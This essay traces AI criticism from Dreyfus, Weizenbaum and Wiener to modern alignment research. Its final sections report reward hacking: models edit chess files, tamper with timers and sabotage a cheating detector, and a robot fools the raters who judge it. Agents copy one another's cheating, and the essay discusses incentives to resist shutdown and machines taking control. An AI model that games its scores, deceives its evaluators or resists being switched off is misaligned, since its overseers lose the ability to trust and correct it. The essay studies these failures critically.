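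Dreyfus took from Heidegger the claim that people experience a situation as already meaningful and pick out separate facts only afterwards, if they need them. He took from Merleau-Ponty the claim that they can do this because they have bodies that cope with their surroundings without analysing them. Human needs also help determine what people notice. A thirsty walker notices the café without having to rule out the bank next door. A computer, with no body or needs, starts with isolated facts and has to work out which ones matter. Dreyfus thought that rules for doing so would need further facts about the situation. He had thus reached the wider frame problem by a different route.

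The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, who wrote the book's preface, summed up Dreyfus's conclusion by saying that he saw computers as "limited not so much by being mindless, as by having no body". Dreyfus allowed that people could in principle build an intelligent artificial body out of parts sufficiently like human ones. He denied only that a digital computer could control it with the necessary skill. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, answering a review by the philosopher Bernard Williams, Dreyfus also granted that a catalogue of AI's failures proves nothing about what is possible. He wanted optimists to show how a machine could either do without the human context or have it programmed in.

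### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Papert's furious *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968) answered the RAND report and a 1967 article by Dreyfus. Dreyfus had argued that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert replied that this is a routine engineering question to which Heidegger is irrelevant. A ball travelling at 10 metres a second crosses the table in about 0.27 seconds, and in that time a computer that does 200,000 operations a second can do about 55,000. Whether that is enough depends on the program and the arm. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm won 13 of its 29 matches against human players, beating all the beginners and none of the most advanced.

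Papert complained more generally that Dreyfus thought of one way to write a program, saw that it would fail, and concluded that no program could succeed. Dreyfus worried, for example, about how long a computer takes to find an item in a long list, as if it had to read the items one by one. Searching a million names that way takes about 500,000 comparisons on average. If the names are in alphabetical order, a program can check the middle name, discard the half that can't contain the target, and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons.

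Papert also rejected Dreyfus's appeal to how thinking feels. A clear blue sky looks smooth, although the retina that registers it is a mosaic of separate cells. Similarly, a chess player's sense of taking in the whole board at once shows little about the underlying process and nothing about how a machine must play. This is a strong reply to Dreyfus's chess examples, but it has less force against his example of the organist, which rests on how quickly people learn, not on how learning feels.

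Dreyfus had mentioned in his report that a child beat a chess program in 1960. In 1967 he played Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and lost. Papert reported that the machine won "effortlessly" while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press, and put the story under the heading "Nor Can Dreyfus", right after "Computers Can't Play Chess". Dreyfus protested that he had only described what programs could do at the time. This was true of his remark about the child, but he had also placed chess among the activities that digital computers could not fully master. His loss proved little, since he was an amateur, but Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov thirty years later did refute him on chess.

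Papert was too confident about the state of the field. He denied that it was stagnating and said outsiders mistook the move from showpiece programs to technical problems for a lack of progress, as if they had expected every aeronautical engineer to build a whole aeroplane. Dreyfus had a better point than Papert allowed. He quoted Bar-Hillel's warning that the step from not doing something at all to doing it a little is much smaller than the next step, to doing it well, and the programs of the 1960s did mostly stay small. Relations between the two men may not have been as bad as the memo suggests. In 1972 Dreyfus thanked Papert and other readers, writing that without their help his book would have been "easier to read, but also easier to dismiss".

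The Dreyfus brothers renewed the argument in the 1980s. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, agreed that the problem of common sense was unsolved but said this did not prove it unsolvable. Researchers had posed the problem in the 1950s and found a formal way to withdraw conclusions only in the late 1970s. He also repeated Papert's point that people cannot observe by introspection the steps by which they see that two things are alike, but such steps may still exist. When he reviewed the third edition of Dreyfus's book in 1996, McCarthy doubted that Dreyfus had read enough recent work to call symbolic AI a degenerating research programme.

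### Dreyfus and the trained networks

Dreyfus wrongly predicted that progress in chess and language would require an entirely different sort of computer. Ordinary digital computers now translate, converse and beat the best human chess players. His position in the 1972 book was less restrictive. He pointed out there that a digital computer can simulate a net of randomly connected nerve cells, and that such a program would not follow the kind of heuristic rules that Newell, Simon and Minsky were writing.

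Several of Dreyfus's criticisms apply to hand-written rules but not to trained networks. Experts often cannot state the rules behind their skill. People tried for decades to write common sense down as a list of facts, and nobody succeeded. Programs that searched such lists for the relevant fact got lost in them. A network learns from examples, so nobody has to state the rules or list the facts, and these objections therefore helped the rival school, which built networks. In their 1988 essay "Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain", Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described one school as relying on logic and problem solving and the other on statistics and learning.

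The brothers did not expect networks to succeed easily either. A network generalises from its examples in some way, but they saw no reason why it should be the human way. They wrote that to learn human-like associations from its own experience, rather than ones specified by a trainer, a network would have to share people's needs and emotions and have a body like theirs. Language models fall between these cases, because no trainer specifies their associations one by one, but they learn from text written by people with bodies and needs.

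Defenders of Dreyfus can point to the models that recommended walking to the car wash, since a system that has never washed a car might well give a short distance too much weight. But when Li, Zhang and colleagues tested models on pairs of nearly identical questions, the best model separated the cases about as well as the human raters did. A system can therefore make that kind of judgement without a body, at least if it has enough text from people who have one. The tests don't show whether a machine could do so without such text, or whether judging like this amounts to understanding.

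Yang, Campbell and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model had developed something like variables, which counts against Dreyfus. He expected the rules to disappear once researchers stopped writing them, but some of them returned through training.

In the 1990s the sociologist Harry Collins accepted Dreyfus's predictions but not his theory. In *Embedded or embodied?*, his review of the third edition, he objects that Dreyfus treated culture and social life as matters of informal skill but exempted science and mathematics, which created a false division between formal and informal knowledge. Later developments support Collins on this point. Networks that learned from examples now write both letters and mathematical proofs, and nobody gave them the formal skill separately.

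Dreyfus's critique of AI is popular again. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* compares the enthusiasm to a conspiracy theory in which "the truth was there all along", and also presents Papert's rebuttal of Dreyfus. Its caution is fair, because Dreyfus's 1965 report was about programs whose rules people wrote. Critics who cite the report against language models need a separate argument about systems that learn.

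### ELIZA

Weizenbaum's doubts began with ELIZA, a program he published in 1966 and named after the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess. It kept no model of the conversation and only matched patterns in the words of a sentence, such as his example "It seems that you hate me".

| Step | What ELIZA does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a keyword | Looks for words on its list | "you" |
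| Take the sentence apart | Tries the pattern *anything*, "you", *anything*, "me" | It seems that / you / hate / me |
| Build a reply | Puts the third part into "What makes you think I … you" | "What makes you think I hate you" |

Keywords had ranks, so ELIZA could choose among several in one sentence. "Everybody" ranked above "I", so someone who typed "I know everybody laughed at me" would be asked whom in particular they had in mind. If a sentence contained no keyword, the program said something like "Please go on", or returned to an earlier remark that had included the word "my". In the best-known transcript, the user types only the word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. The program had found no keyword and used a stored remark, though the question seems perceptive.

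The patterns came from a separate script, and the famous script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' remarks back to them. Weizenbaum picked this role because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The user thus supplied the understanding the program lacked.

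The reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum. According to a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, people wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some thought it had solved the problem of understanding language. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues imagined a computer that could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, still asked him to leave the room while she used it. Uenuma (2026), in *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, quotes his conclusion that such programs could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

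"Delusional" is too strong for most of this, since the secretary can hardly have believed there was a person in the machine, and people also write diaries they would not show to anyone. But Weizenbaum noticed that people can respond to a program as they would to a listener even when they know how it works. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* describes a recent case in which OpenAI's head of safety posted about a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with ChatGPT's new voice mode.

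### What computers ought not to do

Weizenbaum, unlike Dreyfus, put no limit on how intelligent machines could become. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people learn what matters in human life by living one, through childhood, illness, love and loss. A computer gets its knowledge in another way, so he thought its intelligence would be alien to certain human affairs, however intelligent it became.

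Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* centres on a distinction between deciding and choosing, according to Just Tech's article on the book. Deciding is a computation that a program can carry out, while choosing takes judgement, which can include non-mathematical things such as emotion. A court's computer could work out from a table that an offence carries 24 months, but whether to be lenient with this defendant is a choice. Weizenbaum attributes to McCarthy the question "What do judges know that we cannot tell a computer?" and reports that McCarthy thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question itself a monstrous obscenity.

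Weizenbaum's wider target was what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason, the habit of asking only how to reach a goal and never whether to pursue it. The University of St Andrews' text *Computer Power and Human Reason* retells his example from the Vietnam War. Scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as a technical alternative.

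The book mixes two arguments. The first is that a computer would judge badly because it lacks the experience that a judge or therapist draws on. Better machines could refute this prediction. The second is that having a machine judge or treat people wrongs them, however good the results. Only the second supports the claim that some decisions should stay with people even if machines could make them well.

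### The quarrel with McCarthy

McCarthy's review called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. He circulated a draft in spring 1976, and Weizenbaum (1976) replied on 16 April in *A Response to John McCarthy*. Weizenbaum was angriest about a remark linking the book to "new left" politics, which he compared to calling someone a "commie". He also denied saying that computers could not reason as powerfully as people, and quoted his own sentence that he saw "no way to put a bound" on computers' intelligence.

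McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed most sharply about therapy. McCarthy asked why anyone would object to a machine that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that what the patient loses matters. Surgeons must see a patient as an object while operating, but some come to see everyone that way, including themselves. Weizenbaum feared that patients treated by a computer would learn to see themselves as objects, which he did not consider a cure.

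In his *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy withdrew his claim that science is the main source of knowledge, because Weizenbaum had pointed out that nobody learns who their father is from science. He replaced it with "the main reliable source of general knowledge" but admitted that this did not satisfy him either. He also thought work on a computer therapist was premature. But he rejected the argument from alien experience, citing people who are deaf and blind and still come to see the world much as others do. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since such people still have human bodies, families and needs.

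He also asked how a "poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not committing an obscenity. Weizenbaum had no good answer. His book condemned projects that substitute a computer for human respect, understanding and love. It also condemned research on speech recognition, because he expected governments to use it for eavesdropping and saw no pressing human problem it would help solve. His fear of surveillance was reasonable, but his criteria would have stopped research that now gives deaf people live captions.

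Others in the field thought the quarrel hid the book's merits. Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's AI laboratory thanked McCarthy for his review, but wrote in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976) that the harsh accusations obscured "important concerns". Later readers have been more critical. The historian Sarasin (2022), for example, finds the argument backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory.

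Guest (2026), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, suggests a way to narrow Weizenbaum's question. Guest treats AI as a relationship in which artefacts seem to do people's cognitive work, with alarm clocks and abacuses among the examples. Some of these relationships enhance human thinking, some merely replace it, and some displace it, which Guest considers harmful. On this view, a therapy program might help one patient prepare for sessions with a therapist and leave another without one.

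McCarthy wanted to judge a therapy program as doctors judge a drug, by testing whether it works and what side effects it has. Such a test could cover Weizenbaum's fear about what happens to patients, since researchers could ask them before and after treatment how they see themselves. His objection to the computer as judge is harder to test, because a computer may wrong a defendant even if the sentence it gives is the right length.

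## Wiener's warning of 1960 and the argument over machines' purposes

Weizenbaum wanted his colleagues to leave some research undone. Wiener had begun refusing such work nearly thirty years earlier. When a scientist at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime paper that might help with guided missiles, he refused in an open letter, which the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947. He wrote that the only practical use of such missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki nobody could assume that handing over scientific information was innocent. He admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere, so he knew his refusal was only a protest.

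In 1949 a large corporation asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control devices. He refused to advise it and wrote to the president of the car workers' union instead. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he described the small, cheap computer he would have recommended, which would read photoelectric cells and thermometers, move machinery, and check the results. He expected this to lead to "the factory without employees", and to a crisis within ten to twenty years. He suggested that the union could help make the machines and keep the profits for workers, or try to suppress the idea, and he promised to support either choice.

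Wiener (1950) presented the argument to the general public in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He held that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. In the revised edition of 1954 he still predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke", though two meetings with business managers had made him less gloomy.

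*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* reports that more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of the car workers' union. But over longer periods, automation seems to have had much less effect on unemployment across the economy. Wiener's reasoning explains the early job losses but not the smaller long-term effect, because it covers people who do the same job as a machine and leaves out the jobs that appear elsewhere.

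In the early 1950s Wiener thought the main danger came from the people who would own the machines. A French friar, reviewing *Cybernetics*, had imagined a machine that governs a state. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to rule anyone, but he feared that a few people might use it to control the rest. By 1960 he was also warning that a machine can do harm by doing exactly what a well-meaning person told it to do.

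### A machine that beat its programmer

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture that *Science* printed that May, by rejecting the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Turing had already answered the same objection from Lady Lovelace. Wiener's evidence against it was Samuel's draughts program, which chose moves by adding up points for features of the position.

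Wiener's book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) gives two possible sets of weights, 9:4:4 and 10:3:2, for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. The scores for the two moves below are invented.

| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Total at 9:4:4 | Total at 10:3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 39 | 38 |
| Move B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 42 | 35 |

Changing the weights a machine uses to choose its moves can change which move it plays. A learning machine adjusts these weights based on its past games, favouring whatever was associated with winning. Its style of play therefore changes in ways its programmer did not choose. According to Wiener, such a machine could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours, and so had escaped his fully effective control.

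In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener conceded that Samuel was no expert and could win again after some practice. He added that Samuel would have had no trouble beating the checkers program if he had foreseen all its new habits. This shows that a programmer may be unable to predict a program, not that he has lost control of it. The designer of a pocket calculator can't match it at arithmetic but can still switch it off.

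Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but answered that this may take years, while the machine may finish its task in minutes. Similarly, a driver who takes a second to react at 30 metres a second travels 30 metres before braking.

Wiener then applied his theory of feedback. A person who is able to switch a machine off can still lack the information to know when to do it, like a patient with healthy muscles who has lost the sense of where his limbs are. Suppose a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible makes 2,000 more a day than people buy. Its owner can stop it on any day, but if he doesn't find out about the surplus for six months, about 360,000 unsold bottles will already be in the warehouse.

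### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener's most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to start a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real experience would wipe out humanity, and it would pursue whatever the games rewarded. If the score is the enemy's losses minus one's own, a strike in which the enemy loses 100 and one's own side loses 90 scores 10. Peace scores 0, so the machine strikes. Wiener called such an outcome a victory on points at the cost of every interest that people have at heart.

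Wiener also compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. This comparison is the weakest step in the paper, because the Greek slaves had wishes of their own and Wiener gave no reason why an intelligent machine would have any. It works better as a point about delegation, since the more an owner relies on a servant's judgement, the less the owner can check it, whatever the servant wants.

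In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener expected similar results when people do not fully communicate what they want to a machine that acts too fast for them to interrupt. He wrote that they had better make sure the purpose they give such a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

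In 1964 Wiener explained that people usually avoid the father's mistake by comparing each intermediate result with what they hoped for and turning back if it looks wrong, so they do not need to state their wishes completely in advance. They lose this protection with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Safety devices help only against dangers that somebody has already thought of.

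He also criticised "gadget worshipers", who like machines partly because they can blame a machine for a terrible decision. For translation, he recommended keeping an expert human critic, who would teach the machine by correcting it, as a schoolteacher corrects pupils.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel disagreed with Wiener's interpretation of his program, and *Science* printed his reply in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out nothing that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

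The same view was common among computer people. Good (1962) remembered hearing constantly at conferences that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, except when it goes wrong.

Samuel accepted that programs would become much more flexible. According to Burck's (1964) *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, he expected programs to modify their own rules, to modify how they modified them, and even to design more powerful machines. But he thought people would have to show them how at every stage. He concluded that people would remain superior to machines, because instructing a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine itself has.

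Most of Samuel's reply misses Wiener's argument. Wiener's bottle factory has no will, and its only purpose comes from its programmer, but the programmer did not intend to bankrupt the owner. Samuel's view of machines makes the problem clearer, because a machine that has only its instructions cannot detect what they leave out. His reply is stronger against Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves, which does suggest that machines will develop wishes of their own.

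Even there, his choice between believing in magic and believing that people are mechanical is less awkward than he supposed. Newell and Simon told Burck that a person is no more and no less determined than a computer, since genes and experience program people too. If so, an intention can come from outside a person or machine and still be their own.

Samuel allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion. By the article's own figures (10 billion cells at 5 cents, each with 100 connections at 1 cent), the cost would be about $10.5 billion, roughly 100 million times less. The more important mistake was to assume that builders would first have to understand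 the brain, since engineers got today's networks to work without doing so.

Samuel did not change his mind. In 1981 he commented on one of Wiener's calmer papers for the editor of Wiener's collected works. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and said that events had shown them to be largely unjustified. In a draft, he accused those who agreed with Wiener of "flaying the computer for man's failings" (Samuel, 1981). This is unfair to Wiener, who had written in 1954 that the danger came from what people make of machines. Samuel was right that computers had done far more good than harm by 1981, but few of them learned from experience, and Wiener's warning was mainly about machines that do.

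### What learning programs did

Two later experiments test both men's claims. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, with the game's score as its goal. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, a harmless instance of the failure Wiener had described in his war game example.

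Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that a machine can also go wrong when its goal is stated correctly. They rewarded a program for reaching a coin in a simple video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end.

The second experiment is a problem for both Wiener and Samuel. The researchers wanted the program to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, which met Wiener's demand, but it learned to run to the right. Samuel would have to say that the program's apparent intention came from a person, but nobody involved had intended that. He could reply, correctly, that the program followed the learning rule, but knowing that rule is not enough to predict what the program will do in a new level.

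### Turing and Good on machines taking control

Turing had raised the possibility of machines taking control nine years before Wiener's paper. He gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) as a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people's "feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way mentioned in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

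In another broadcast that year, Turing mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments" to keep machines subservient. He called the danger remote but "not astronomically remote", as quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*. Wiener's bottle factory example shows the weakness of relying on the switch, which is that someone has to know which moments are strategic.

Turing's prediction is incomplete, because being cleverer than people would not by itself give a machine a reason to take control. Wiener's argument about purposes helps to supply one, since even a machine with an ordinary purpose may have a reason to resist interruption. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later illustrated this with a robot sent for coffee, which cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

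The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, explained in 1965 how machines might get so far ahead. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

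Good's definition guarantees the first improvement but not the explosion. The explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder, which his argument does not establish. Suppose the first machine gains 1 unit of ability over its designers, and each later gain is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the multiple is 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total gain never reaches 2. If the multiple is 1.5, the total gain passes 113 after ten machines.

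Good's condition that the machine be docile is one Wiener doubted anybody could meet. Good mentioned it only in a subordinate clause, but much of the later work on alignment has been about that condition.

### From Wiener's sentence to the alignment problem

In 2014 Russell joined the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek in warning that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The best-known link between Wiener and present-day research is a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues. They begin by quoting Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine, and call the difficulty he described the "value alignment problem". Alignment now usually means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users want.

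Russell explained why a small omission from a machine's goal can do great damage. If the goal depends on only some of the things the machine can change, the machine will often push the others to extremes. The bottle factory's goal leaves out fuel, so the machine will burn an extra tonne of coal to make one more bottle. A weak machine would find few such trades, but a powerful one would find nearly all of them.

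Russell's main addition was to drop Wiener's assumption that people had to get the purpose right before they started a machine they could not interrupt. He proposed leaving the machine uncertain about what people want and letting it learn from what they do. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to show that such a machine can have a reason to let people switch it off.

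Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 units to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of doing 20 units of harm. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for the owner to allow or stop the action.

| What the robot does | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits for an owner who always judges correctly | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
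| Waits for an owner who judges correctly 60 per cent of the time | 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 3.2 |

Waiting for the owner's decision is best if the owner is reliable, because the robot learns something from it. If the robot were certain that the action was good, waiting would gain nothing. This is one answer to the problem of the slave. The robot defers because doing so serves its own goal of benefiting the owner, and its intelligence does not make it less willing to defer.

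The answer has limits. In the last row the robot does better by ignoring its owner, and waiting would be better only if the owner were right more than two-thirds of the time. Ryan Carey, then a researcher on AI safety, pointed out in 2018 that the incentive can also disappear if the designers give the robot a mistaken idea of what people might want. So the designers still have to describe the robot's uncertainty correctly, even if they no longer have to state its exact purpose.

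In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues developed something close to Wiener's human critic. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked more like one. The robot learned from about 900 such judgements, and nobody had to define a backflip. When they tried to teach a robot hand to grasp a ball, however, it sometimes learned to hover between the ball and the camera, and people approved because it appeared to be grasping the ball. Developers of language models now use the same method on a huge scale, so this weakness matters to them too.

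### Winning without doing the job

Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the point of the score. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found it in the most capable language models of the time.

In February 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked models to win at chess against a very strong program. The models could type commands on the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its games, for example by editing the file that stored the position, and won that way in 6 per cent. Wiener had warned that a machine told to win would pay no attention to anything except victory according to the rules. o1-preview did not keep even to the rules, because the instruction mentioned only winning.

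In June 2025 METR, which measures how well AI systems do long tasks, reported similar behaviour in work closer to real jobs. Sydney Von Arx, Lawrence Chan and Elizabeth Barnes found reward hacking in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) by OpenAI's o3 at a set of AI research tasks. When o3 had to make a program run faster, it sometimes tampered with how the time was measured. On a larger set of software tasks it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 per cent). One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks. The rate of cheating therefore seems to depend heavily on opportunity, and neither figure measures how often it happens in ordinary use.

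Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, tested whether agents pick up cheating from each other in 17 preregistered experiments on six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that seldom cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheating accepted. Seeing a teammate's cheating rejected made little difference. Agents that had started to cheat continued on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

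Wiener considered one machine with one badly stated purpose. Vaid's result adds a danger Wiener did not describe. Correct instructions to each agent may not be enough if one finds a shortcut and the others can see it.

### Whether language models are literal-minded

Wiener's machines had no information beyond the goal they were given. The bottle factory's program did not include its owner's wish to sell the bottles. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text by people who want many things at once, and it can usually infer what a request leaves unsaid. If a user asks for a way to raise £200, it will not suggest the fatal accident to his son that brings the money in "The Monkey's Paw".

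In Burck's article, the psychologist Ulric Neisser had described the older danger. He said computers were single-minded, while human activity serves many motives at once, so a person can do the right thing in circumstances nobody foresaw. Neisser thought that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than people. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued along similar lines that GPT-4 could already judge fairly well whether an outcome was good by ordinary human standards. Many earlier writers on AI risk had expected it to be very hard to give a machine that kind of judgement.

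This is a good objection to the bottle factory as a picture of present systems, though models still miss some unstated requirements, as when some recommended walking to the car wash. The evidence on cheating also supports the objection, though uncomfortably. When METR's researchers asked o3 ten times whether one of its tricks fitted what the user wanted, it answered no every time. It could tell what the instructions meant but did something else. Vaid's agents did not behave literally either, since they changed their behaviour after seeing a teammate's example, even though their instructions stayed the same.

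An experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, published in November 2025, shows how much the wording of instructions can matter. They trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in other ways, and in 12 per cent of trials it sabotaged code for a tool meant to detect such cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as often, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the cheating meant in light of the instructions, which a draughts program that adjusts its weights could not take into account.

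In the 1954 edition of his book, Wiener compared a machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw, which takes instructions literally. He compared a machine that learns to the genie in the bottle, because it is in no way obliged to make the decisions that people would have made or would accept. By 1964 he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. Most people quote that later view, but the earlier one fits language models better.

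Barnett's critics make a similar distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it. A model's understanding of what people want helps its users only if training has also made it act on that understanding, but training rewards whatever passes the tests or pleases the judges. Russell's remedy is open to the same doubt, because a machine could learn exactly what people want and still not be motivated to act on it.

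Machines that understand ordinary language have removed much of one of Wiener's two difficulties, the poor communication between people and machines about what people want. The other, intervening in time, does not depend on how literally the machine takes instructions. Someone who gives an agent a day's work and looks only at the final test results is in much the same position as the owner of the bottle factory. Checking the agent's changes every hour takes up some of the time saved by delegating, but it restores the feedback that Wiener thought essential.
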